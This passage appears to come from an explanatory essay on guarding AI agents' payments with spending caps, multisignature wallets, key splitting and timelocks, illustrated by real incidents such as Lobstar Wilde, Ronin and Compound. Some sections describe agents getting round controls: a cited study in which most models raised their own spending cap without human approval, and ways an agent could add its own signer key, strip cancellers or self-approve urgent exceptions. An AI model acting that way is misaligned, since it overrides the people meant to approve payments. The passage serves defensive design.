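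A more serious problem is that the formula assumes p doesn't depend on T. This is reasonable for mistakes, since an agent that misreads an invoice isn't aiming for a particular amount. The assumption fails if the agent, or someone manipulating it, reacts to the threshold. Suppose attackers who know the limit ask for slightly less, so that 5% of payments just under $500 are bad. For those payments, review breaks even at $100. If the company lowers its threshold to $100, the attackers can ask for $95, and an agent can get around any threshold by splitting payments. The formula is a sensible starting point for ordinary errors, but the company has to rely more on its allowlist and cumulative limits to guard against deliberate abuse.

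### The mistaken tip

Lobstar Wilde, the trading agent that gave away a fortune in tokens when it meant to leave a small tip, made an ordinary error. Its developer, an OpenAI employee named Nik Pash, told the story as pashpashpash in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*. He gave the agent a social media account and a wallet containing $50,000. Strangers then created a cryptocurrency in the agent's name and gave the agent 5% of the supply, or 52 million tokens. The agent began regularly buying a few hundred dollars' worth of these tokens and sending them to people who begged it for money.

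In February 2026 a software error made the agent's session unusable, and Pash had to start a new one. The agent recovered its habits by reading its old conversations, but not the information about the 52 million tokens. When a stranger asked for about $320 to treat an uncle's tetanus, the agent bought about $300 worth of tokens. It then checked its balance, mistook the whole 52 million for the tokens it had just bought, and sent them all. Pash at first suspected prompt injection but found no sign of an attack.

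Accounts of the loss vary. The agent put it at about a quarter of a million dollars, according to Finder. The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), an entry in a register of AI incidents, gives $441,000, and Pash says roughly $450,000. SolanaFloor, a Solana blockchain news site, reports that the recipient sold the tokens for about $40,000. A newly created token may have a high quoted price but few buyers, so selling 52 million at once pushes the price down.

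Pash had told the agent to "make no mistakes", but that didn't help. Keeping a small balance, as Fireblocks advises, wouldn't have been enough either. Pash put in only $50,000, but anyone can send tokens to a cryptocurrency address, and strangers had sent this one far more. The balance would have limited the agent's spending only if someone had kept moving unexpected deposits out of its reach.

An allowlist of payees would have stopped the transfer, but it would also have stopped every other tip, because the agent's routine was to send money to strangers. A cap of $500 on each payment or a daily limit of $2,000 would have allowed the normal tips and blocked this one. But to apply either limit, the engine would have needed a dollar price for an obscure token, and caps that count only USDC and EURC, like Circle's, wouldn't have applied to it. Wang's engine keeps separate limits for each token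 and refers a payment to the principal if its token has no limit, so this payment would have gone to Pash first.

Pash could also have set the limit in tokens. At his valuation, $300 bought about 35,000 of them, so a cap of 100,000 would have left plenty of room for tips and still blocked a transfer of 52 million. He would have had to adjust that cap as the price moved. A dollar cap would have avoided this, and even a rough price would have been enough to catch a mistake this large. At the $40,000 the recipient reportedly got, the transfer was still 80 times a $500 limit.

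## The case for a second signature on large payments

A cap would have stopped Lobstar Wilde's gift of 52 million tokens, but some large payments are correct. The company in the earlier example needs its $18,000 server, so somebody has to decide whether to pay that bill. With co-signing, the agent can't make that decision alone.

### Maker and checker

Banks used maker-checker long before they had AI agents. The rule requires a second employee to approve each payment, so a clerk who wants to steal needs an accomplice, and a colleague may notice if a clerk types an extra zero. It also hinders an outsider who has stolen one employee's password.

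In *Choice Escrow and Land Title v. BancorpSouth Bank* (2014), the Eighth Circuit, a US appeals court, considered the case of a customer that had turned down this protection. Choice, a Missouri company that held buyers' money until property sales closed, paid sellers by wire through its bank's website. The bank offered dual control, which held one employee's order until a second employee logged in separately and approved it. Choice declined twice. The second time, an executive explained that one colleague was often alone in the office and "that would be really tough unless we all shared pass words". A fraudulent email later infected an employee's computer with a virus, and in March 2010 a thief used the virus to log in as that employee and wire $440,000 to Cyprus. The court held that Choice had to bear the loss because it had refused a reasonable safeguard.

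The court thought dual control would have caused Choice little trouble. One employee could have entered a wire in the morning and another approved it in the afternoon, and Choice usually knew the closing dates of its sales well in advance.

Choice had also declined a spending limit, but one might not have helped. Its ordinary wires ranged from a few thousand dollars to a few hundred thousand, and it had sent at least one payment larger than the stolen sum. A cap high enough to allow that payment would have let the theft through. A second employee reviewing the queue would have found a wire to Cyprus that nobody in the office had requested.

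This protection depends on the two employees being independent. The court estimated that one in a few thousand people who receive a scam email clicks on the link. At one in 3,000, the chance that two particular employees both click is one in nine million, but only if the two clicks are unrelated. A thief who controls one employee's email can write to the other as a trusted colleague, which makes the second click much more likely. And if everyone at Choice had shared passwords, a virus on one computer could have captured both logins.

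*Authentication and Access to Financial Institution Services and Systems* (2021), guidance from the FFIEC, a council of US bank regulators, lists dual control among the protections that banks can offer business customers. It also lists a similar rule for banks' own staff, under which more than one administrator must approve certain changes to critical systems. A company with an agent needs both protections, because otherwise a thief with one administrator's login could raise the agent's limit.

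### How a multisignature wallet counts approvals

On a blockchain, no bank holds the payment in a queue, so the account's code has to count the approvals. In an m-of-n multisig, the code requires signatures from m of the n keys. Suppose the company pays for its server in stablecoins from a 2-of-3 wallet, and the agent, the finance manager and the managing director each hold one key.

1. The agent proposes a transaction. It contains the supplier's address, the token, the amount and a serial number that prevents anyone from using the same approval twice.
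2. Software turns the transaction into a hash, a short string of characters that acts as its fingerprint. Changing the amount from $18,000 to $18,001 produces a completely different hash.
3. The agent signs the hash with its key. The finance manager compares the payment with the purchase order and signs the same hash with another key.
4. The wallet's code calculates the hash again from the transaction, checks that each signature comes from a different key on its list, and counts them.
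5. If there are at least two valid signatures, the code sends the money. If there is only one, nothing happens.

Because each signature covers one exact transaction, the agent can't get approval to pay for the server and then use that approval to pay someone else. But people can't read the hash they sign, so they rely on a screen to show them which transaction it stands for. A false display can fool all the signers at once, as happened at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit.

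### Splitting one key

The company could instead divide a single key among several people. Shamir, in *How to Share a Secret* (1979), considered a company that signs its cheques digitally. Giving every executive a copy of the key would let any of them misuse it, while requiring all of them to take part in every signature would be safe but slow. Shamir proposed giving each executive a magnetic card with one piece of the key. The signing machine uses any three cards to rebuild the key, signs the cheque and then destroys its copy of the key, so a dishonest executive needs two accomplices.

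In the simplest case, any two pieces are enough to recover the key. The key is a number, say 1,234, and a straight line starts at that height and rises by a random amount, say 166, with each step to the right. The first holder gets the line's height after one step, which is 1,400, the second gets 1,566, and the third gets 1,732. Any two of these points determine the line, so any two holders can work out that it starts at 1,234. A single point fits a line from every possible starting height, so one holder alone learns nothing about the key. To require three pieces, the company uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine. Real systems also replace ordinary arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime number, which keeps all possible keys equally likely.

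Shamir pointed out that senior people could hold more pieces than junior ones. If a payment requires three pieces, a company could give its finance director two and give one each to the agent and several managers. The agent could then make a payment with the director or with two managers, but not alone.

One weakness is that the whole key exists for a moment inside the signing machine, where an intruder might copy it. Threshold signatures avoid this by letting the holders use their shares to sign jointly, without ever putting the key together. In *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, a survey of how agents use these networks, Algithami (2026) links the move towards such methods to the control a signing key gives its holder over the money.

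*Securing Bitcoin wallets via dsa ecdsa threshold signatures* argues for threshold signatures over Bitcoin's multisig, which costs more in fees, limits the number of keys and makes a business's approval rules public. Some of that publicity is useful to a company overseeing an agent, because a multisig leaves a record of which keys approved each payment. A threshold signature looks like an ordinary signature, so the company has to keep its own record of who took part. An auditor checking whether a person approved a payment would therefore have better evidence from a multisig.

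### Safe's set-up for agents

*Human approval for AI agent actions*, a guide from the multisig wallet maker Safe, recommends a 2-of-3, 3-of-5 or 5-of-7 wallet with the agent as one signer. The agent has only one key, so every payment needs at least one human signature. The agent prepares a payment, signs its hash and sends the payment and signature to Safe's online service. The payment then appears in a queue in the human signers' app, where they can sign it and, once there are enough signatures, execute it.

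An attacker who manipulates the agent can therefore only get it to propose a transaction. Safe tells users that nobody can compromise the account by talking the agent into a malicious transaction, but that is true only if the humans refuse to sign it. Co-signing also slows payments, and Safe expects that collecting approvals can take minutes or hours.

The two humans in a 2-of-3 wallet can sign without the agent, so they can still make payments if the agent breaks down, or move the money away if it misbehaves. This also means the agent can't stop them from stealing the money together.

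Safe's sample code has the agent create the wallet and name the other signers. A company that follows it should check the list of signers before putting money in. If the agent had added a second key of its own to a 2-of-3 wallet, it could make payments without a human's signature.

### What a spare signer costs

Suppose the agent has proposed and signed a bad payment, and each human who reviews it mistakenly signs 10% of the time, independently of the others. If the wallet has only one human signer and requires both that person's signature and the agent's, the payment goes through 10% of the time.

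In a 2-of-3 wallet shared by an agent and two humans, either human can complete a payment the agent has signed. If each human independently refuses a bad payment with probability 0.9, both refuse with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the payment goes through 19% of the time, compared with 10% when there is only one human co-signer.

In a 3-of-5 wallet where the agent holds one key and four humans hold the rest, a bad payment signed by the agent goes through only if at least two humans approve it by mistake. If each human independently has a 10% chance of doing so, the chance that none does is 0.9⁴, or 65.6%, and the chance that exactly one does is 4 × 0.1 × 0.9³, or 29.2%. The remaining 5.2% of bad payments get through.

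Wallets have spare signers because people lose keys. A bank can reset a forgotten password, but if a wallet needs two signatures and only one key is left, nobody can move the money again. The last column of this table assumes that each key, including the agent's, has an independent 2% chance of being lost before anyone can replace it.

| Wallet | Human signatures needed | Bad payment goes through | Lost keys lock the money |
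|---|---|---|---|
| 2-of-2 | 1 of 1 | 10% | 4% |
| 2-of-3 | 1 of 2 | 19% | 0.12% |
| 3-of-3 | 2 of 2 | 1% | 5.9% |
| 3-of-5 | 2 of 4 | 5.2% | 0.008% |
| 5-of-7 | 4 of 6 | 0.13% | 0.03% |

The spare key in a 2-of-3 wallet makes a lockout far less likely, but it also gives the agent a second person to ask for a signature. The wallet counts only signatures, so a refusal doesn't block a payment. If the finance manager rejects a suspicious invoice without telling anyone, the managing director may sign it an hour later.

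A small company can get most of both benefits by keeping the spare key in a physical safe and using it only when someone loses another key. The agent then has one person to persuade, so the rate for bad payments falls back to 10%, and a lost key still doesn't lock up the money. If both humans need to sign regularly, anyone who refuses a payment should have to warn the other before that person decides.

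The 5-of-7 wallet needs four human signatures for every payment, and its low figure of 0.13% depends heavily on the signers making mistakes independently. Suppose 5% of bad payments are convincing enough to fool every signer, and separate mistakes bring each signer's total error rate to the same 10%. The 5-of-7 wallet then lets through about 5% of bad payments, roughly 40 times as many as before, while the 3-of-5 wallet's rate rises only from 5.2% to 6.5%. Extra signers do little to prevent a mistake they all share, as when three people approved a mistaken transfer at Citibank in 2020.

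### Who holds the keys

Signatures can also fail together when one organisation controls several of them. This happened in March 2022 at Ronin, the blockchain behind the game Axie Infinity. Ronin had a bridge, a system that held customers' money while they used equivalent tokens on another blockchain. Withdrawals needed signatures from five of nine computers called validators.

Sky Mavis, the company behind the game, ran four of the nine, according to Ronin's *Back to Building* (2022). A separate organisation, Axie DAO, ran a fifth. In November 2021, Axie DAO let Sky Mavis sign on its behalf to cope with a rush of users. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission. Attackers who tricked one Sky Mavis employee therefore got all five signatures. They took cryptocurrency worth $625 million, according to Blockworks' *Axie Infinity Developers ‘Made Some Trade-offs’ That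 Enabled $625M Ronin Breach*, and Sky Mavis didn't notice for six days.

The wallet required five signatures, but breaking into one company was enough to get them. Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) explains that Sky Mavis had chosen five because some validators kept falling behind the rest of the network. After the theft, the company raised the number to eight. That made forgery harder, but it also let two slow validators hold up every withdrawal.

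A company setting up a wallet for an agent should count the separate people and computers an attacker would have to compromise. If the finance manager keeps a key on the laptop where the agent runs, a single break-in could give an attacker two of the three signatures. Temporary permissions should also expire on their own, since people forget to withdraw them.

### Can another AI model co-sign?

A second AI model could check invoices at any hour and would cost far less than a person's time. But its signature would add little protection if it made the same mistakes as the first model.

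Models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes coincided, even when different companies had built them.

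Newer models show the same pattern on a task closer to approving a payment. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses was better. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. If two models were each wrong 8% of the time and their errors were independent, the second would repeat 8% of the first one's mistakes. At 7.7 times that rate, it would repeat about 62% of them and catch the other 38%.

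Adding more models doesn't help much. If n judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, a standard formula puts the number of independent judges they are worth at

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured a correlation of 0.39 among nine models from seven families, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent judges. Even an unlimited number of models with that correlation would be worth only 1 / 0.39, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. The models had to decide how one sentence bears on another, and people disagree about many of the examples. Mistakes over invoices might overlap less, because an invoice either matches its purchase order or doesn't.

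Human errors seem to be more varied than those of AI models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from three companies, while the usual range among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. The human figures come from earlier research on other questions, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is large.

These results count more against a panel that decides by majority than against a co-signer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of legal questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Yet at least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions. A co-signer has a veto, so one model that detects the problem can stop the payment even if the others miss it. But 15 models with vetoes would also stop many good payments. A veto from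 one extra model is more practical, especially if it sends the payment to a person instead of cancelling it.

A company can also choose a checker that differs more from its agent. Hossain and colleagues found little correlation (0.07) between the errors of leading models and those of smaller open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. But the smaller models were right only 66% of the time on the same task, so one of them would probably raise many false alarms. Giving the checker different evidence may be better. A checker that sees the purchase order and the supplier's usual account details, but not the agent's explanation, is less likely to repeat the agent's reasoning.

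None of these experiments involved payments or an attacker. Someone who plants text in an invoice is trying to cause the same mistake in every model that reads it, so the models' mistakes could overlap more than ordinary errors do. A policy engine doesn't have this weakness. It could hold its own key and sign only when the payee and amount match an approved order, though it would miss any problem its rules don't cover. For the $18,000 server, the company could reasonably use a second model or a policy engine as an extra check, but the evidence doesn't support replacing the finance manager with either.

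### Keeping the approval away from the agent

A human signature protects the money only if the agent can't sign for the human. In *I-HITL*, Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026) found that nine of ten AI models raised their own spending cap without human approval in at least one run. The approval must therefore go through a channel the agent can't access.

Breckenridge and colleagues also prove mathematically that a separate channel is necessary. If a person's only link to the payment service is a computer that the agent controls, the service receives only what that computer sends, so no set of rules can reliably distinguish the person's approval from the agent's. The person therefore needs to approve payments through something the agent doesn't control, such as a separate phone.

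A separate device isn't always enough. When the company registers the finance manager's phone, the payment service needs proof that the key was created inside that phone. Otherwise, the agent could have created it. Breckenridge and colleagues built a working version that gets this proof from the security hardware in ordinary iPhones and Android phones, and the person approves each request with a button press or a biometric check. They conclude that common methods such as authenticator apps don't meet the full requirement.

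In Safe's set-up, this means the human signers should keep their keys on devices the agent can't access. Safe lets them approve payments in a browser or on a phone. If a manager's agent also operates the browser, the manager should use a phone that the agent can't access remotely.

The hardest person to protect against may be the manager, who may tire of approving invoices and want to give the agent the means to do it. Choice's executive, similarly, could imagine dual control working only if everyone shared passwords. Breckenridge and colleagues propose a stronger standard for this case that requires approval to come from a person, even if that person would rather leave it to the agent. A password fails that standard because the manager can tell it to the agent. A key locked inside a phone is much harder to hand over, although the manager can still approve a payment without reading the invoice.

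## The case for a delay before large payments take effect

A delay lets someone object to a payment without requiring anyone to approve it. If the invented company's bookkeeper is at the dentist while the $2,400 air conditioning bill waits, the repair firm still gets its money on Wednesday. A co-signer has to spend time on every payment, mostly approving good ones. The cryptocurrency project Hifi describes its delay as a "time-delayed, opt-out" pattern.

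A delay also lets anyone with the right to cancel stop a payment alone, whereas one co-signer's refusal doesn't block a payment from a 2-of-3 wallet. Adding a second person to watch for bad payments therefore makes the money safer. The drawback is that a thief may get the money if a watcher is away, while a co-signer's absence only leaves a supplier unpaid.

### How a timelock works

On a blockchain, a timelock enforces the delay. OpenZeppelin, which audits smart contracts and publishes standard ones, advises keeping the funds in the timelock itself. An agent with the key to a separate wallet holding the money could skip the wait. For example, a company could pay a repair bill in stablecoins from a timelock with a minimum delay of 24 hours.

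1. **Queue.** The agent schedules a payment to an exact address for an exact amount. The contract identifies the payment by its hash and starts a timer. The agent can choose a longer wait than the minimum, but not a shorter one.
2. **Wait.** The payment sits in a public queue. Monitoring software can send the bookkeeper the payee and the amount.
3. **Cancel.** Anyone with the canceller role can remove the payment before it goes out.
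4. **Execute.** After 24 hours the payment is ready, and someone with the executor role triggers it. The contract then marks it as done.
5. **Expire.** In some timelocks, a payment lapses if nobody executes it within a set period.

OpenZeppelin automatically makes anyone who can schedule a payment a canceller too. The company needs to add the bookkeeper and the finance manager as cancellers, because otherwise only the agent could cancel the agent's payments. The company can let anyone trigger a payment that is ready, though OpenZeppelin urges caution with this setting. The administrator's role is the most sensitive, because the administrator can grant and revoke the other roles. An agent with this role could remove the bookkeeper as a canceller and then schedule any payment. The timelock itself holds the administrator's role, and OpenZeppelin advises any person who also has it during set-up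 to give it up promptly.

Compound, a cryptocurrency lending service, uses a timelock to delay changes to its software and spending from its treasury. Holders of its COMP token vote on each proposal. According to Compound's documentation, voting lasts three days, and a proposal with a majority and at least 400,000 votes in favour then waits another two days. In *Compound v2 proposal execution and timelock*, cursedid0l writes that the wait can be from 2 to 30 days, and that an action expires if nobody executes it within 14 days after that. A similar expiry rule for AI agents would stop a forgotten payment from going out months later, after the company had paid the supplier some other way.

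Compound's lenders have a second protection, because they can withdraw their money before a change they dislike takes effect. A company whose agent has queued a bad payment cannot do the same, since the queued money is its own, so it depends entirely on someone cancelling the payment.

### Why changes to the rules must wait too

In OpenZeppelin's contract, any change to the minimum delay must go through the same queue as a payment. Otherwise, a thief could set the delay to zero and make the payment a minute later. If the delay is 24 hours, a thief's attempt to remove it is publicly visible for a day before it takes effect.

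The same reasoning applies to raising a limit, adding a payee to the allowlist or replacing a signer. None of these moves money, but each can let a large payment through later without a check. OpenZeppelin's *Timelock API Reference* describes a version in which every change to the timelock's settings has to wait. It also warns that, unless the company's software accepts only one named timelock, someone with the right roles can bypass the queue by creating a new timelock with no delay and sending a transaction through it.

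Changes that tighten the rules should take effect immediately. If the bookkeeper finds a fault and wants to freeze the agent, a day's delay would only give a thief more time to take money.

Deciding who may cancel a change to the list of cancellers is harder. In Maple's *GovernorTimelock*, the canceller can cancel any queued proposal except a change to roles. This prevents a bad canceller from blocking their own dismissal, but it also prevents a good one from stopping a thief from replacing them. A company could give the power to cancel role changes to someone else, such as the managing director.

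### Payments that banks hold

Singapore makes bank customers wait after a change that a thief might have made. Goh and Tok's *Singapore to implement Shared Responsibility Framework for phishing scams* describes a rule in force since 16 December 2024. A customer who activates a digital security token, which approves transactions, or logs in on a new device can't do anything high-risk for 12 hours. Mondaq's *Combatting Payment Account Fraud* gives adding payees and changing contact details as examples, and Baker McKenzie's *Singapore* reports that the 2023 proposal also listed raising transaction limits. The bank must alert the customer to the new token or login, so a phishing victim has time to block the account.

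Singapore's seven major retail banks also delay payments that would quickly drain a large account, according to the Association of Banks in Singapore's *Banks to launch enhanced safeguards from 15 October 2025* (2025). The rule covers accounts with at least S$50,000. If a digital payment, together with withdrawals over the past 24 hours, would take out more than half the balance, the bank holds it for 24 hours or rejects it. The bank does the same with every later payment from the account. It tells the customer at once, and it releases a held payment after the wait unless the customer cancels it.

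Suppose a thief gets into an account holding S$80,000, sends S$30,000 in the morning and tries to send S$15,000 in the afternoon. The morning payment goes through, but the afternoon payment would bring the total to S$45,000, more than half the balance, so the bank stops it. A thief who knew the rule could take exactly S$40,000 and come back after 24 hours, when the remaining S$40,000 would be too small for the rule to cover. The bank's other fraud checks might still catch this.

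Customers can't approve a payee in advance to avoid the hold, according to the Association of Banks in Singapore's *FAQs On Banks' Enhanced Fraud Surveillance Safeguards Against Rapid Account Draining* (2025). The hold doesn't apply to recurring payments and bills from organisations the bank recognises. It covers only personal accounts, so it wouldn't protect a company whose agent pays invoices.

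British banks can hold a payment for longer than usual only if they have a reason to suspect that particular payment. They normally have to deliver a payment by the end of the next business day, according to the Regulatory Policy Committee's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 impact assessment*. Since 30 October 2024 they have been able to delay a suspect payment until the end of the fourth business day after receiving the order. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) says that a bank must have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer, and must establish them by the end of the next business day. The fact that a payment is unusual isn't enough to justify a delay. The bank may use the extra time only to contact the payer or others who can help it decide whether to pay,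 and it must pay as soon as it has established that it should.

These terms fit some of an agent's failures better than others. A forged invoice that fools the agent is fraud by an outsider, so the bank could hold the payment if it had grounds for suspicion. If the agent adds a zero to a genuine bill, that is an error rather than fraud, so the bank has no right to the longer hold. Larger companies can also agree with their bank that the rule won't apply to them. A company that uses an agent would do better to build the delay into its own policy engine.

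There is little direct evidence of how well these holds work. The Association of Banks in Singapore reports that scam cases fell by 26% in the first half of 2025 and that banks' security measures averted S$78 million of losses in the first seven months. Both figures predate the hold, which began in October. Gan (2026), the deputy prime minister, told parliament in *Written Reply To Singapore Parliamentary Questions On The Shared Responsibility Framework* that a substantial number of the payments banks flag turn out to be legitimate, but gave no count of scam payments that customers had cancelled during the wait. In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority expects banks to record each delay's length, the grounds for suspicion and whether the payment went through. Those records would show how often a hold stopped a payment, but not how many of the stopped payments were fraudulent.

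Gan also said that victims made or authorised the transfer themselves in 79% of scam cases. For the delay to help, these people have to change their minds within the 24 hours, perhaps while the scammer is still talking to them. An agent's principal, such as the bookkeeper, is in a better position because they didn't choose the payment and have no reason to defend it.

### What a day's wait is worth

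Suppose that somebody is always watching, and that the time they take to notice a bad payment follows an exponential distribution with a mean of m hours. This means that the chance of noticing in the next hour stays the same however long the payment has waited. A delay of t hours then catches a share of bad payments equal to

1 − e^(−t/m).

If the time it takes to notice a bad payment is exponentially distributed with a mean of 12 hours, a 24-hour delay catches 1 − e^(−2), or 86%, of bad payments. A 48-hour delay catches 98%, so the second day adds much less than the first.

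If nobody watches on Saturday or Sunday, a bad payment that enters the queue on Saturday morning has no chance of being caught before it goes out on Sunday morning. For payments that arrive evenly through the week, the average chance of catching a bad one falls from 86% to 66%. That average overstates the protection if an attacker can choose the day.

| Delay | Someone always watching | Queued as Saturday begins, nobody watching until Monday |
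|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 63% | 0% |
| 24 hours | 86% | 0% |
| 48 hours | 98% | 0% |
| 72 hours | 99.8% | 86% |

In an ordinary week, a 72-hour delay always includes at least 24 watched hours, but if Monday is a public holiday, it may include none. Counting the delay in business days, as the British rule does, avoids this problem. Unwatched nights also make a delay less effective. If staff watch for eight hours a day and the mean of 12 hours counts only watched time, a 24-hour delay catches 49% even in midweek.

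A second watcher can partly make up for a shorter delay. If two people each take 12 hours on average to notice a bad payment, and notice independently, the first to notice takes six hours on average. A 24-hour delay then catches 98% of bad payments, as many as a 48-hour delay with one watcher. The two are unlikely to be fully independent, though, since each may assume that the other is looking.

The formula also assumes that someone would eventually notice every bad payment. If one in five bad payments is a forgery the bookkeeper would never question, the share caught with a 24-hour delay drops from 86% to 69%, and no delay can catch more than 80%. Whether people read such notices at all is a separate question.

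### The $24 million grant that Compound undid

In July 2024, a delay gave Compound time to undo a payment that voters had already approved. The Golden Boys, a group led by a large investor known as Humpy, wanted to invest some of Compound's treasury in the group's own product. The group requested 499,000 COMP, worth about $24 million, in the Compound proposal *Trust Setup for DAO investment into GoldCOMP* (2024). The proposal passed on 28 July by 682,191 votes to 633,636. Only 57 addresses voted, according to Rekt's *The Humpy Dance*. Humpy defended the plan as a way to earn a return on idle tokens, while critics called it an attack on the treasury.

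The grant still had to wait two days in the timelock. The proposer could withdraw it during that time, but objectors could cancel it only if the proposer's voting power fell below the minimum for making proposals. On 28 July, opponents proposed handing the timelock to a group of community members who could cancel transactions. Compound's timetable required a three-day vote and a two-day wait, so that proposal couldn't take effect before 2 August, while the grant would be ready on 30 July.

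The opponents therefore bargained. CoinDesk's *COMP Token Rises as Whale Backs Down on Supposed 'Governance Attack'* (2024) reports that Humpy agreed to withdraw the grant in return for a scheme that would pay 30% of Compound's market reserves each year to people who staked (locked up) their COMP. Rekt dates the cancellation to 29 July, though CoinDesk wrote on 30 July that Humpy had not yet formally withdrawn the grant. The delay probably saved the treasury's $24 million, but Compound had to make a concession to get it back. Humpy held COMP himself and had a reason to settle, but a thief who had taken over a company's agent would not, so the company needs somebody who can cancel a payment without the thief's agreement.

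Compound created that power the following month with *Add Proposal Guardian to Governor Bravo* (2024), which let four of the eight signers of a community multisig cancel any unexecuted proposal. OpenZeppelin warned in its audit that this guardian could veto its own replacement. In response, Compound gave the role an expiry date, initially six months away, but put off OpenZeppelin's suggestion to limit the length of a term in the code.

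The guardian's power expired on 11 September 2025, and Compound's members proposed a renewal only on 14 September, according to Compound's *Renew Proposal Guardian Role for the Community Multisig* (2025). The queue had no guardian until the renewal had gone through a vote and the timelock. In February 2026, Compound Foundation's *Extend Proposal Guardian Role for the Community Multisig* (2026) extended the term to 28 February 2030. That makes another lapse unlikely, but anyone who captured the multisig could block their own removal for years. A company could avoid both problems by renewing its canceller's term every few months, with a reminder well before each expiry date.

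### Beanstalk's Easter weekend

Beanstalk, a stablecoin project, lost about $181 million in April 2022 even though its emergency procedure included a 24-hour wait. Halborn's *Explained* reports that the procedure let a two-thirds majority carry out a proposal after the wait, without going through the usual process. The attacker submitted two proposals that would drain the project's funds. Sophos' *Beanstalk cryptocurrency heist* reports that the attacker disguised the theft as a $250,000 donation to Ukraine and carried it out over the Easter weekend.

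The 24-hour wait came before the decisive vote, when the proposals had nowhere near enough support to pass and so looked likely to fail. The attacker then took out a flash loan, which is borrowed and repaid within a single transaction, and used it to buy enough voting power for a two-thirds majority. The attacker voted, emptied the funds and repaid the loan at once, keeping about $76 million. Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack* reports that the auditing firm Omniscia blamed this weakness in the voting system. Two days later, Beanstalk was offering a bounty for the return of 90% of the stolen money, according to *Hackers stole $182 million in crypto* (Morris, 2022).

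The delay on an agent's payment should start only after the last approval, when nothing about the payment can change. Otherwise an agent could queue one that still needs a signature, wait out the delay while everyone ignores the payment, and get the signature just before the money moves. The notice should also come from the transaction itself, so that a bookkeeper sees which accounts will receive money and how much, rather than only a label such as "donation, $250,000".

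### When the repair has to wait

Three years before the disputed grant, Compound's timelock did harm by slowing the repair of a bug. On 29 September 2021, Compound carried out an update with a bug that let some users claim far more COMP than they were due. The Block's *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded* reported that they took about 168,000 COMP, worth around $50 million, within hours. Any repair had to go through the same process as the update, which took at least seven days, according to Blockworks' *Leading DeFi Protocol Compound Leaked Over $100 Million in Rewards*.

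The losses grew in the meantime. The following Sunday, someone moved another 202,472 COMP, worth $68 million, into the faulty contract, and four users drained $21.5 million of it, according to Forkast's *Bug bites DeFi protocol Compound again*. Compound's members had proposed a stopgap within hours of discovering the bug. It passed its vote, but its proposer cancelled it because it would have broken other companies' software. The repair took effect on 8 October. Compound Digest's *Compound Treasury Updates, COMP Bug Fix, Dynamic Risk Parameters* (2021) reported that about 200,000 COMP were still missing.

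The timelock accounted for only two of the seven days. Without it, review and voting would still have taken about five, and the repair would probably have come just too late to prevent Sunday's losses. The faulty update had passed with 729,781 votes in favour and none against, and the bug was not caught during the timelock that followed. This is weak evidence against delaying payments, because a subtle software mistake is much harder to spot than an unfamiliar bank account. It is better evidence for letting someone stop an agent immediately, even if restarting it has to wait.

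### Payments that lose value by waiting

Holding payment of an ordinary invoice for a day does little harm. If a bill is due in 30 days, the agent can queue the payment on the day the bill arrives, and even a week's delay won't make it late. But a trade that made sense on Tuesday may be a bad one on Wednesday, and if it waits in a public queue, other traders can see it and buy first.

The formula for catching bad payments gives a rough idea of how much waiting is worth. Let p again be the chance that a payment is bad, assume that nobody can recover a bad one, and suppose waiting costs a fraction k of the payment's value each hour. Another hour of delay is worth having as long as

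(p / m) × e^(−t/m) > k.

The first hour of a delay is the most valuable, because that is when the most bad payments have yet to be noticed. If 1% of payments are bad and the mean time to notice is 12 hours, the first hour saves an average of about 0.083% of the payment, a rate of 2% a day. An agent whose purchases lose more than 2% of their value per day of waiting shouldn't have a delay. If they lose 0.25% a day, the best delay is about 25 hours. The size of the payment doesn't affect this calculation. The reason to delay only large payments is that the bookkeeper would get too many notices if small ones were delayed too.

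Banks leave customers to bear much of this cost. The Association of Banks in Singapore advises people to plan ahead for time-sensitive transactions such as share purchases. In Britain, a bank that holds a payment must cover interest and late charges that result directly from the delay, but the Financial Conduct Authority says the bank doesn't have to cover an investment the customer missed.

A trading agent could trade immediately within its account but wait before sending money out of it, much as Schwab lets clients' models trade but not transfer money. This works only if the company also restricts what the agent may buy. Otherwise, an attacker could take the money without a transfer by persuading the agent to spend its whole balance on a worthless token that the attacker is selling.

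For an urgent purchase, the company could let a co-signer release the payment early. Singapore's banks similarly let customers skip the 24-hour wait by confirming the payment at a branch, at a cash machine or by phone, depending on the bank. The agent should have no access to whichever method the company chooses, or it could declare every payment urgent and approve the exception itself.

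## The case for signed conditions instead of approval at payment

With thresholds, delays and co-signing, the size of a payment determines how closely it is checked. Critics argue that size is a poor measure of what an agent has permission to do. In November 2026, Wagman imagines asking an agent to plan a family holiday on a budget of $5,000. The agent books non-refundable flights on the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. It also accepts an offer from the airline's own agent that quietly drops the checked bags. Every payment is authorised and every merchant delivers what the agent ordered, but the family doesn't get the holiday it asked for. A lower cap wouldn't help, because flights on the right weekend might cost just as much.

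A company can have the same problem with a payment that saves it money. PYMNTS describes a company that approves a renewal with a named supplier. If its agent buys from a cheaper seller instead, the corporate card stays further below its limit, but the purchase goes beyond what the company approved. The company may have chosen its supplier for reliability, and a fraudster would also quote a low price.

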